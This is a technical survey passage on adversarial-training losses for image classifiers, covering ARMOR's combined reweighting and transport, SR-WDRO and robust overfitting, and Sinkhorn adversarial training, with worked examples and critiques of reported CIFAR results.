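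Dong and colleagues separately trained the generated version with entropy weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Robustness generally rose with the weight up to a point, then fell. Their other experiments used 0.01, which is surprisingly high for images of this size. The formula sums the entropy over 3,072 values, so confining each value to half its range would reduce the weighted entropy term by 0.01 × 3,072 × log 2, or about 21. An adversarially trained network's loss rises by far less than that within 8/255, so the best distribution should be close to uniform noise.

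The learned distributions differ from uniform noise. The PGD-trained network had 49.97% accuracy on samples from the explicit version, about the same as its 50.03% under 20-step PGD. On an undefended network, samples for the same image were on average 1.95 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points. Uniform noise would give about 1.42, so many of the learned perturbations must lie near the edges of the ball. The program may have averaged the entropy over the pixel values instead of summing it, which would make the effective weight about 0.000003. Seven steps may also have been too few to reach the best distribution. In either case, the weight of 0.01 cannot guide the choice of η in the entropic loss.

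## Losses that both move and reweight images

Most of the losses described so far let the attacker either move images or reweight them. ARMOR, a family of methods from Birrell and Ebrahimi, lets the attacker do both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also combine moving and reweighting in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, but their aim is to stop robustness from decaying late in training.

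### The cheapest two-stage route

ARMOR prices the change from the training data P to another distribution Q as a route with two stages. The attacker first reweights the training images, which gives an intermediate distribution R, and then moves the reweighted images to reach Q. The optimal-transport-regularised divergence is the price of the cheapest route:

D^c(Q‖P) = min over R of { D(R‖P) + C(R, Q) }

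D is a divergence such as the KL, and C is a transport cost. The attacker may skip either stage, so the combined penalty never exceeds D alone or C alone. The attacker only reweights images when the penalty for moving them is much larger than the penalty for reweighting, and only moves them when it is much smaller.

The Sinkhorn distance uses the divergence to spread each image into a cloud of points, whereas ARMOR uses it to penalise unequal weights among images and moves each image to a single point.

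Suppose the attacker has a total budget κ for the route, and let λ be the price per unit of budget. Once R is fixed, the best destination for an image does not depend on its weight. Each image therefore solves the same search as in WRM:

φᵢ = max over x′ of { L(θ, x′, yᵢ) − λ · c(xᵢ, x′) }

What remains is to choose weights that maximise the average of φ, less λ times the divergence. This is pure reweighting with φᵢ in place of the ordinary loss. With the KL divergence, the training problem becomes

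min over θ and λ > 0 of { λκ + λ · log( (1/n) Σ exp(φᵢ/λ) ) }

and image i gets a weight proportional to exp(φᵢ/λ). Other f-divergences need one more number, a threshold that training adjusts along with λ. Under the α-divergences, which use powers of the probability ratio, images far enough below the threshold get zero weight until their loss rises again.

### One training step

Images A and B have losses of 0.1 and 2.0 and slopes of 0.4 and 2. With a transport cost of half the squared distance and λ = 4, A moves 0.1 and B moves 0.5, as before. Their penalised losses φ are 0.12 and 2.5, so their KL weights are proportional to e^0.03 and e^0.625.

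| Attacker may | A: loss, weight | B: loss, weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10, 0.50 | 2.0, 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Reweight | 0.10, 0.38 | 2.0, 0.62 | 1.27 |
| Move | 0.14, 0.50 | 3.0, 0.50 | 1.57 |
| Do both | 0.14, 0.36 | 3.0, 0.64 | 1.98 |

Moving and reweighting the images together adds 0.93 to the average loss, more than the sum of the 0.22 and 0.52 that the two changes add separately, because the extra weight falls on the image whose loss the movement has greatly increased. The attack's total cost is about 0.125, with 0.042 from reweighting and 0.082 from movement.

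B gets both the larger move, because its loss is steep, and the larger weight, because its penalised loss is high.

For each mini-batch, the training program does the following:

1. Add a little noise to each image, then climb L − λc for a fixed number of steps.
2. Adjust λ, by a gradient step or by repeatedly halving an interval.
3. Update θ with the gradients at the moved images, weighted by exp(φᵢ/λ).

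The weights depend on the batch, so the same image counts for more among easy images than among hard ones.

In the image experiments, hard examples get larger perturbations only if the cost function allows it. The TRADES and MART versions of ARMOR let images move anywhere inside a fixed ball but never outside it, so λ affects only the weights. In the UDR version, the cost is zero inside the ball and the square of the excess distance outside it, so hard examples can move past the boundary.

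### ARMOR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

On MNIST, Birrell and Ebrahimi trained a network with four convolutional layers at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.1, a third of the usual size, and attacked it with 40-step PGD at the same size. Robust accuracy was 97.10% with PGD training, 97.68% with ARMOR using the KL divergence, and 97.31% with ARMOR using an α-divergence. Mixing clean images into the training loss raised the two ARMOR figures to 98.11% and 98.05%. For the α-divergence version, adding clean images improved robust accuracy by 0.74 points, while switching from PGD training to ARMOR improved it by only 0.21.

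The CIFAR experiments used a ResNet-18, with ten attack steps in training. The sizes were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, in both training and testing. Accuracy in per cent, without → with ARMOR:

| Base method | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, UDR-PGD | 81.7 → 80.3 | 52.9 → 53.6 | 48.4 → 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.8 → 80.8 | 51.9 → 53.8 | 49.1 → 51.8 |
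| CIFAR-10, MART | 81.9 → 81.0 | 53.3 → 56.2 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100, UDR-PGD | 73.5 → 70.5 | 45.1 → 46.7 | 41.9 → 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 68.1 → 67.1 | 49.7 → 50.3 | 46.7 → 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 68.1 → 65.5 | 49.8 → 52.1 | 44.8 → 50.2 |

The abstract reports gains of 1.9 and 2.1 points under AutoAttack. Those figures compare ARMOR-TRADES with UDR-TRADES, and the two methods differ in both the cost and the weights. The TRADES and MART rows above keep the hard ball fixed, so they are better tests of reweighting. They show gains of 2.4 to 5.4 points, while clean accuracy falls by up to 2.6 points. The table doesn't report variation across seeds and covers only one perturbation size per dataset.

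Most of the baseline figures, however, come from Bui and colleagues. Birrell and Ebrahimi reran only UDR-PGD, using the original code, and got 52.9% under PGD on CIFAR-10, where Bui and colleagues had reported 48.9%. This four-point difference between runs of the same method is larger than any gain under PGD in the table. The gains under AutoAttack are also smallest in the comparison with UDR-PGD, at 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100.

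An ablation on MNIST gradually removes the reweighting by mixing the reweighted loss (share β) with the unweighted loss (share 1 − β). Both clean and robust accuracy fell considerably as β approached zero, which Birrell and Ebrahimi take as evidence that the weights matter. But with a soft cost and a fixed budget κ, an attacker who can't reweight uses the whole budget on movement. In the two-image example, λ would fall from 4 to 2.9 and B would move 0.69 instead of 0.5. The ablation can therefore change the movement as well as the weights, and excessive movement could cause some of the drop in accuracy.

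### Robust overfitting

A four-point difference between runs is not unusual in adversarial training, because results depend a lot on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images rises sharply after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls for the rest of training, while the robust loss on the training images keeps improving. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps rising slowly even after a network fits its training images perfectly.

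Robust accuracy under PGD at the best point and at the end of training, in per cent:

| Dataset and attack | Best | Final | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, r = 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, r = 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, r = 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, r = 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |

Stopping early recovers the lost accuracy and changes some older comparisons. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from plain PGD training by stopping it at the best point. This matches the 56.6% reported for TRADES and removes TRADES's lead of nearly ten points over PGD training. When they ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They also tried weight penalties, several kinds of data augmentation and smoother learning-rate schedules, but none was clearly better than early stopping. Only training with additional unlabelled images improved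 on it, giving better networks at some points but erratic results.

### A divergence term for sampling error

Liu and colleagues found that UDR overfits in the same way. They attribute this to sampling error, because the attacker moves the training images, which are only a finite sample of the population that the test images come from.

A KL limit is a natural way to allow for sampling error, but it is not enough on its own. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) points out that the KL divergence from a finite set of images to a continuous distribution is infinite, so no KL ball around the training set contains the true distribution. The ball has to be enlarged a little by letting the images move. When the training data are not corrupted, the paper's method, HR, combines reweighting with a hard ball around each image.

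Liu and colleagues replace the hard ball with a Wasserstein limit. In their statistically robust Wasserstein DRO (SR-WDRO), the attacker may choose any distribution in the set

U(P) = { Q : there is an R with W(P, R) ≤ ρ and KL(R‖Q) ≤ γ }

The attacker first moves the images within an average budget ρ to get R, then reweights R within a statistical budget γ to get Q. ARMOR reweights first and uses one budget for both stages. The KL divergence here is also in the opposite direction, KL(R‖Q), which is infinite if Q gives zero weight to any image in R but stays finite if Q adds new images. With γ = 0.1, the attacker can put 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%, of the weight on the worst image in the whole space, which could be a photograph with the wrong label.

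Liu and colleagues call the exact problem intractable, and their training program leaves out this possibility. It moves the images with UDR's search and then chooses weights for the batch that maximise Σ wᵢLᵢ, subject to

−(1/n) Σ log(n·wᵢ) ≤ γ

The solution has the form wᵢ = b/(n·(h − Lᵢ)), where n is the batch size, h is above the highest loss, and b makes the weights sum to one. After their moves, A and B have losses of 0.14 and 3.0, so γ = 0.1 gives them weights of 0.29 and 0.71.

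Those two weights would be the same if the losses were 0.01 and 0.05. With a fixed penalty, the weights even out as the network fits its data, but with a fixed budget, the attacker keeps reweighting until the end of training, when robust overfitting sets in. ARMOR with a hard ball also keeps reweighting, since it learns λ to fit a fixed κ. The drawback of a fixed budget is that a single outlier can get far more weight than the other images. If one image in a batch of 128 has a far higher loss than the rest, it can get about 12% of the weight at γ = 0.1, instead of 0.8%.

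The program's two stages are also less coordinated than the best attack would be. An attacker who knew the later weights would use more of the movement budget on images about to gain weight, but UDR's search doesn't take those weights into account.

### The generalisation bound

The main theorem says that the worst-case training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the loss under attack for the whole population:

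P( for every θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] ≤ L_{ρ+σ,γ}(θ) ) ≥ 1 − e^(−γn) · (4/δ₀)^m

L_{ρ+σ,γ} is the highest expected loss over the set above, with a slightly larger movement budget ρ + σ, and n is now the number of training images. m is the number of balls of radius δ₀ needed to cover the space of images. For the version of the Wasserstein distance used in training, δ₀ is σ divided by one plus the diameter of that space. The bound holds for every network at once and does not depend on the number of weights.

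For CIFAR-10, however, the guarantee is vacuous at the settings in the experiments. With n = 50,000 and γ = 0.1, the first factor is e^(−5000). With σ = 2/255 and pixel values from 0 to 1, δ₀ is 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The probability is then positive only if m is below about 720. Two images in a ball of radius δ₀ differ by at most two brightness steps at every pixel, and different photographs are almost never that close, so covering the training images alone takes close to 50,000 balls.

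Liu and colleagues reply that images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But even a 26-dimensional cube as wide as the brightness range needs about 10⁵⁵ of these balls. Raising γ doesn't fix the bound, because with 50,000 balls γ would have to be about 7, and the attacker could then put 99.9% of the weight on the worst image in the space. The program also minimises a smaller loss than the one in the theorem, because it reweights only the images in the batch.

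*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) proves that the lowest worst-case loss on the training sample converges, from both sides, to the lowest worst-case loss on the population at the same budget. The result covers soft balls and ARMOR's reweighting, and it is more informative than an upper bound alone, which may be far too high. For movement without reweighting, the chance that one loss exceeds the other by more than a complexity term plus s is at most exp(−2ns²/B²), where n is the number of training images and B is the highest possible loss. With n = 50,000, B = 10 and s = 0.1, this is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. The proof requires a loss that is bounded and cannot change too fast with the pixels. The complexity term shrinks as n grows under suitable assumptions, but it is presumably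 still large at 50,000 images for networks that overfit as badly as those of Rice and colleagues.

### Separating reweighting from movement

The experiments of Liu and colleagues are more informative than the bound. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) at 8/255, with γ = 0.1 and three random seeds, and compared four methods that cross the two ingredients. Accuracy at the end of training, in per cent:

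| Training | Ball | Reweighting | Clean | AutoAttack, r = 4/255 | r = 6/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | hard | no | 84.80 | 65.18 | 53.30 | 41.62 |
| UDR | soft | no | 83.87 | 64.92 | 53.80 | 42.81 |
| HR | hard | yes | 83.95 | 65.09 | 53.70 | 41.99 |
| SR-WDRO | soft | yes | 83.34 | 65.76 | 55.09 | 44.06 |

SR-WDRO's lead over PGD training grows with attack size, from 0.6 points at 4/255 to 1.8 and 2.4 at the larger sizes, but it scores 1.5 points lower on clean images. The standard deviation across seeds is below half a point in every cell.

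In Birrell and Ebrahimi's tests, moving the images accounts for nearly all the robustness, since ordinary training leaves 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding only the soft ball raises accuracy by 1.2 points at 8/255. Adding only reweighting raises it by 0.4, which is within the variation between seeds, but reweighting adds 1.25 on top of the soft ball. The two seem to help each other, though three seeds are few for such a small interaction. Testing with PGD overstates the benefit of reweighting. HR leads PGD training by 2.4 points under 200-step PGD, but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack.

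All of these figures come from the last epoch. Liu and colleagues also recorded the best robust accuracy during training, for four sizes used in both training and testing. Under ten-step PGD, final / best, in per cent:

| Size | PGD | UDR | HR | SR-WDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 54.33 / 60.41 | 54.35 / 60.85 | 55.23 / 58.67 | 56.52 / 59.57 |
| 8/255 | 45.16 / 52.91 | 46.60 / 53.23 | 47.32 / 51.23 | 48.58 / 51.95 |
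| 10/255 | 38.51 / 46.45 | 39.54 / 47.33 | 41.78 / 45.70 | 43.52 / 46.47 |
| 12/255 | 34.16 / 41.79 | 35.93 / 42.69 | 37.69 / 41.50 | 39.45 / 42.24 |

Reweighting raises the final accuracy but lowers the best accuracy at every perturbation size. The gain in final accuracy is larger at 10/255 and 12/255 than at the smaller sizes. PGD training stopped at its best point beats SR-WDRO run to the end by 2.3 to 4.3 points. The best points were picked on the test set, which favours them slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap.

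The pattern was the same for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. SR-WDRO finished at 51.26% and PGD training at 48.81%, but SR-WDRO's best result was 53.87%, below PGD training's 55.64%. On CIFAR-100, SR-WDRO finished 1.2 points ahead of PGD training but peaked 0.4 points below it, and HR finished 0.7 points behind PGD training. Reweighting therefore makes robustness depend less on when training stops, but it does not make the best network more robust.

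A larger γ reduces the overfitting further but also lowers clean accuracy more, to 80.4% at γ = 0.2. Training with a larger ball can also increase robustness. PGD training at 12/255 reached 44.48% under AutoAttack at 8/255, slightly more than SR-WDRO trained at 8/255, but its clean accuracy was 79.55%, compared with 83.34% for SR-WDRO. Among networks trained to the end, SR-WDRO therefore gives the better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. It takes 13% longer per epoch than PGD training, and UDR's search accounts for nearly all of the extra time.

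In the ARMOR table, Birrell and Ebrahimi's UDR network kept 52.9% accuracy under 200-step PGD. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, UDR peaked at 53.2% under ten steps but finished at 44.6% under 200. Birrell and Ebrahimi's network therefore seems to come from near that peak, perhaps because they trained it for less time or selected an earlier checkpoint. If so, ARMOR-UDR is the fairest test on CIFAR-10 of adding reweighting to a network whose training stopped at a good time. There, accuracy rose 0.2 points under AutoAttack and fell 1.4 points on clean images. ARMOR's larger gains over the published TRADES and MART figures could come from reweighting or from a better stopping time. Rerunning those two baselines with the same rule for choosing the checkpoint would settle which.

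## Matching clean and adversarial outputs: Sinkhorn adversarial training

The Sinkhorn losses described so far control how an attacker may alter the training data. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) instead applied a Sinkhorn loss to the network's outputs. Their method, Sinkhorn adversarial training (SAT), attacks each batch with ordinary PGD and penalises the gap between the outputs for the clean and attacked images. They also proposed scoring a defence by the area under its curve of accuracy against perturbation size, because their own curves crossed, so the ranking of defences depended on the perturbation size.

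### Matching means and covariances

SAT develops an idea from Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*. Domain adaptation trains a model to work on data from a different source than its labelled examples. Song and colleagues treat clean and attacked images as two such sources. Their method, ATDA, trains on both, using cheap single-step attacks, and adds three penalties on the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities:

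- the gap between the average clean logits and the average attacked logits
- the gap between the two covariance matrices
- a margin loss, which pulls each image's logits towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres.

Means and covariances fully describe a distribution only if it is Gaussian, which Song and colleagues assume. They also concede that a perfect match between the two distributions would not guarantee similar logits for clean and attacked images of the same class. They use the margin loss to fix this.

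At r = 4/255, ATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.0% to 26.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with single-step training without the penalties. Adding the penalties to PGD training raised accuracy almost as much, from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 30.9% on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalties lowered the accuracy of PGD training by one point.

### The SAT loss

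Bouniot and colleagues replace the separate penalties on means and covariances with one distance between whole distributions:

loss = cross-entropy(attacked images, labels) + S_σ(clean outputs, attacked outputs)

S_σ is the Sinkhorn divergence, the version that is zero when the two distributions are equal. Its transport cost is the squared ℓ2 distance between output vectors, and σ is its entropy weight. The program attacks a batch of 128 images with seven PGD steps and runs the clean and attacked images through the network. It then finds the transport plan with 50 rounds of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which alternately rescales the plan's rows and columns to match the required totals. The divergence has no separate weight in the loss, so σ is the only setting that controls it.

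### From optimal transport to a kernel distance

At σ = 0, the divergence is the ordinary transport cost, which for two batches of equal size is the cost of the lowest-cost one-to-one matching. As σ grows, the transport plan spreads each clean output over more of the attacked ones. In *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) give the divergence's limit for large σ as a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). An MMD compares the average similarity between two distributions with the average similarity within each, using a kernel function to score how similar two points are.

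With squared distance as the cost, this limit is just the squared gap between the two batch means. Mallasto, Gerolin and Minh (2020), in *Entropy-Regularized 2-Wasserstein Distance between Gaussian Measures*, prove that this gap enters the cost in full at every σ. So σ only determines how much the other differences count. Their formula for Gaussians gives an example. Suppose the clean outputs have one dimension and a standard deviation of 3, and the attacked outputs have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1:

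| σ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn divergence | 4 | 3.99 | 3.21 | 0.63 | 0 |

A gap of 2 between the means would add 4 in every column. Changing σ from 1 to 100 therefore both weakens the penalty and changes its shape.

Bouniot and colleagues call σ = 1 a hinge between optimal transport and MMD, citing *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018). But no single value can be the hinge for every network, because the effect of σ depends on the size of the outputs. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten gives σ = 1 the effect that σ = 100 had before.

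### Batches and pairs

Unlike TRADES, which compares each image with its own attacked copy, SAT compares two batches without recording which outputs belong together.

Suppose a cat image and a dog image have clean logits of (3, 0) and (0, 3), where the first score is for "cat", and an attack changes the cat's logits to (0, 3) and the dog's to (3, 0). The clean and adversarial batches contain the same vectors, so the Sinkhorn divergence between them is zero at any σ, even though the network misclassifies both attacked images. The KL penalty in TRADES would be about 2.7 per image.

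The cross-entropy term, about 3.0 per image here, has to prevent such swaps. It covers only the attacked images, so in principle the clean outputs could be swapped instead. That is unlikely if PGD works properly, because the attacker may choose the clean image itself. If the network misclassified that image, the attack should find a point at least as bad.

A partial swap is more of a problem. Suppose the attack moves the cat to (1, 2) and the dog to (2, 1). The lowest-cost plan matches the attacked cat with the clean dog, at a cost of 2, instead of with its own clean copy, at a cost of 8. The divergence then pulls the attacked cat's output further towards "dog". If both terms are averaged over the batch, this pull is about three times as strong as the opposite pull from the cross-entropy at σ = 1, but only about a ninth as strong at σ = 100. Larger batches reduce the problem when they contain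 several images of each class. A batch of 128 has about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only one or two on CIFAR-100.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each image, to clean up images before they are classified. Their contrastive loss rewards similarity between an image's clean and attacked representations and penalises similarity to other images, so in the example it would penalise the swap that the Sinkhorn divergence misses.

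### The area under the accuracy curve

Bouniot and colleagues summarise an accuracy curve by its average height up to a chosen perturbation size R:

AUAC(R) = (1/R) ∫₀ᴿ Acc(r) dr

Acc(r) is the robust accuracy at perturbation size r. Suppose classifier C has 90% accuracy on clean images, 50% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255, while classifier D has 70%, 50% and 30%. With straight lines between these points, both have an AUAC of 50% up to 16/255, although their accuracies differ by 20 points at each end. If the lines continue until they reach zero, the AUAC up to 30/255 is 27.0% for C and 32.7% for D, so the comparison depends on the upper limit.

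The paper uses limits of 16/255 and 30/255 because people start to notice the changes beyond the first and can no longer recognise the class beyond the second. The second threshold is debatable, since *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* puts it at about 0.2, or 51/255.

AUAC is also an average over images. An image whose nearest error lies at distance d contributes d/R, up to 1, and an image the network already gets wrong contributes nothing. Moving one easy image's nearest error from 8/255 to 16/255 therefore adds as much as making eight fragile images robust up to 1/255. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found this weakness in a similar metric, the average radius within which a classifier is provably robust. They matched the best published scores on CIFAR-10 with strategies such as discarding hard training images.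 They also proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius.

The limit R prevents that extreme for AUAC, but a classifier that always answers "cat" still scores 10% on CIFAR-10 because no attack changes its answer. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) uses the Accuracy-Robustness Area, which subtracts the accuracy of such a classifier and sets no upper limit on r. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) objects that this area ignores the accuracy and perturbation sizes that matter in a given application, and the same objection applies to AUAC. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends the full curve, estimated with attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image.

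### The crossing on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, Bouniot and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 with different values of σ and tested it with ten-step PGD. Accuracy in per cent:

| σ | r = 2/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.46 | 28.77 |
| 100 | 47.09 | 24.02 |

The curves cross at a perturbation size of about 5/255, with σ = 100 giving the better classifier below it and σ = 1 above it. Changing the weight β in TRADES produces the same kind of crossing, with the stronger penalty better at larger sizes. Since σ = 1 penalises more of the difference between the batches, some of the crossing between the two σ values may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the choice between transport and MMD. Tuning a separate weight for each σ would show how much.

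The crossing also shows how AUAC depends on its limit. If the gap between the curves changes at a constant rate, σ = 100 has the higher AUAC for any limit below about 10/255. The full results, in per cent:

| σ | CIFAR-10, up to 16/255 | CIFAR-10, up to 30/255 | CIFAR-100, up to 16/255 | CIFAR-100, up to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.44 | 25.32 | 4.16 | 3.48 |
| 0.1 | 39.94 | 28.16 | 5.18 | 4.59 |
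| 1 | 44.26 | 29.69 | 29.69 | 19.83 |
| 10 | 44.69 | 28.09 | 28.55 | 18.08 |
| 100 | 44.38 | 27.11 | 27.59 | 17.30 |

On CIFAR-10, where the network was a small ResNet-20, σ = 10 gives the best result up to 16/255, and even σ = 100 is slightly ahead of σ = 1. In the other three columns, σ = 1 is best.

The collapse on CIFAR-100 at σ = 0.1 and below looks like a training failure. Sinkhorn's algorithm needs more rounds as σ shrinks relative to the transport costs, so 50 may have been too few. False matches between classes could also have contributed, since most classes have only one or two images in a batch.

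### Results against PGD

Bouniot and colleagues then fixed σ = 1 and compared SAT with PGD training, mixed training on clean and PGD images, and ATDA without its margin loss. All the robust networks in this table trained at 8/255. AUAC under PGD, up to 16/255 / up to 30/255, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.79 / 3.09 | 8.80 / 4.69 | 6.03 / 3.22 |
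| PGD | 44.18 / 26.53 | 49.37 / 31.54 | 27.27 / 16.14 |
| Mixed | 40.68 / 22.73 | 49.27 / 30.01 | 27.80 / 16.13 |
| ATDA | 35.58 / 21.63 | 46.19 / 27.94 | 28.59 / 17.11 |
| SAT | 44.26 / 29.69 | 51.93 / 35.12 | 29.69 / 19.83 |

SAT has the highest score in every column, but on the ResNet-20 it leads PGD training by only 0.08 points up to 16/255. Its advantage on that network comes from larger attacks. The two AUAC figures imply that average accuracy between 16/255 and 30/255 is 13.0% for SAT and 6.4% for PGD training. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the averages over that range are 8.6% and 3.4%.

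SAT's lead over ATDA on CIFAR-100 depends on σ. With σ = 10, SAT scores 28.55% for perturbations up to 16/255, just below ATDA's 28.59%. Bouniot and colleagues picked σ = 1 using the same scores that they use to compare the methods, which slightly favours SAT.

SAT's gains at individual perturbation sizes are smaller than the AUAC at 30/255 might suggest. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the WideResNet had 49.31% accuracy with SAT, 46.26% with PGD training and 42.1% with ATDA. In a separate CIFAR-100 test with training at 4/255, accuracy at that size was 42.09% with SAT and 39.91% with PGD training, but SAT was less accurate than PGD training on clean images and under small attacks.

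Training length makes these gaps harder to interpret. Bouniot and colleagues trained the WideResNets for 400 epochs with SAT and 200 with the other methods, and describe all the models as having converged. Rice and colleagues gained about eight points from early stopping at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, more than twice SAT's lead.

### Results against the trust-region attack

The second test used a trust-region attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, with up to 2,000 iterations per image. One search per image gives the whole accuracy curve. AUAC for WideResNets trained at 4/255 / at 8/255, in per cent:

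| Training | CIFAR-10, up to 16/255 | CIFAR-10, up to 30/255 | CIFAR-100, up to 16/255 | CIFAR-100, up to 30/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.56 / 52.05 | 34.93 / 36.07 | 26.76 / 27.25 | 15.55 / 16.64 |
| Mixed | 51.50 / 52.22 | 33.44 / 34.89 | 25.76 / 27.95 | 14.56 / 16.71 |
| ATDA | 49.43 / 50.94 | 31.04 / 33.54 | 30.82 / 30.15 | 19.40 / 19.64 |
| SAT | 54.80 / 56.29 | 35.99 / 41.85 | 29.71 / 27.80 | 18.99 / 19.27 |

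SAT leads in every setting on CIFAR-10, but ATDA does on CIFAR-100, where SAT trained at 8/255 also falls slightly behind mixed training up to 16/255. Bouniot and colleagues attribute SAT's lower scores to its lower accuracy under small attacks.

The shared limits suggest that the perturbations in both attacks are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. If so, neither estimate can be below the true AUAC, and the lower one is closer to it. The PGD attack gives the lower estimate for every CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255. Using these estimates reduces SAT's lead over PGD training, for perturbations up to 30/255, from 5.8 points to 3.6.

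On CIFAR-100, which attack is stronger depends on the network. Using each network's lower score, ATDA beats SAT by 28.59% to 27.80% for perturbations up to 16/255, the reverse of their order under PGD. For perturbations up to 30/255, SAT still leads, 19.27% to 17.11%. The evidence for SAT on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from perturbations larger than 16/255.

### Later tests with AutoAttack

Le, Tariq and Woo (2023), in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization*, retested SAT at 8/255 with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. They ran each experiment three times and used the last epoch. Their comparison includes adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which penalises the distance between each image's clean and attacked logits, and two methods of their own, described below. Accuracy in per cent:

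| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.54 | 46.67 | 45.77 | 59.77 | 24.05 | 23.28 |
| ALP | 86.63 | 46.99 | 46.28 | 60.61 | 26.23 | 24.57 |
| TRADES | 84.71 | 54.23 | 52.06 | 57.46 | 30.42 | 27.15 |
| SAT | 83.19 | 53.52 | 50.73 | 53.61 | 26.63 | 24.32 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 84.26 | 54.51 | 51.97 | 57.69 | 26.01 | 24.35 |
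| OTJR | 84.01 | 55.38 | 52.57 | 58.20 | 32.11 | 28.36 |

SAT still outperforms PGD training under AutoAttack, by five points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, however, its clean accuracy is six points lower. At this perturbation size, the older TRADES loss does better than SAT on both datasets, on clean images and under attack.

Gradient masking is a known risk for losses of this kind. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some TRADES runs, but not others with identical settings, looked far more robust under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. This was mainly because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found errors that PGD missed. The SAT networks show no such sign, since their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.50% under Square Attack, well above the 53.52% under PGD.

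SAT is also slow to train. Le, Tariq and Woo trained it for 400 epochs on CIFAR-100 because it struggled to converge in the 100 epochs that the other methods used. At their reported times per epoch, that is about 98 hours, compared with 21 for PGD training and 27 for TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAT did not converge within 400 epochs. They attribute this to the entropy term, which blurs the transport plan and leaves each attacked output without a clear direction to move in.

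The sliced Wasserstein loss avoids the entropy term used in Sinkhorn adversarial training (SAT). It projects the outputs onto a random line, sorts the clean and attacked values, and pairs them in order, which is the optimal matching in one dimension. It repeats this for many lines. On CIFAR-100, this loss matched SAT's robustness in a quarter of the epochs, with clean accuracy four points higher.

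The full method, OTJR, also penalises how fast each image's output changes along the direction suggested by the matching. This extra term raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. Because the term acts on each image separately, the larger gain on CIFAR-100 may mean that matching batches is too weak a constraint when there are many classes. However, ALP also acts on each image and did hardly better than SAT on CIFAR-100, which counts against this explanation.

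Le, Tariq and Woo report accuracy at several perturbation sizes only for OTJR. Under twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 55.38% at 8/255, 24.57% at 16/255, 9.66% at 24/255 and 0.57% at 64/255. The AutoAttack comparison covers only 8/255, so it does not test SAT at the sizes above 16/255, where Bouniot and colleagues found its largest advantage.

### Output matching in 2026

Matching each image with its own adversarial copy is still a standard approach. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, includes TRADES with β = 6 among its CIFAR-10 methods. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) moves the comparison into the attack, which maximises the cross-entropy plus the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs. The divergence term is meant to stop the attack from settling on images that leave the order of the class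 probabilities unchanged.

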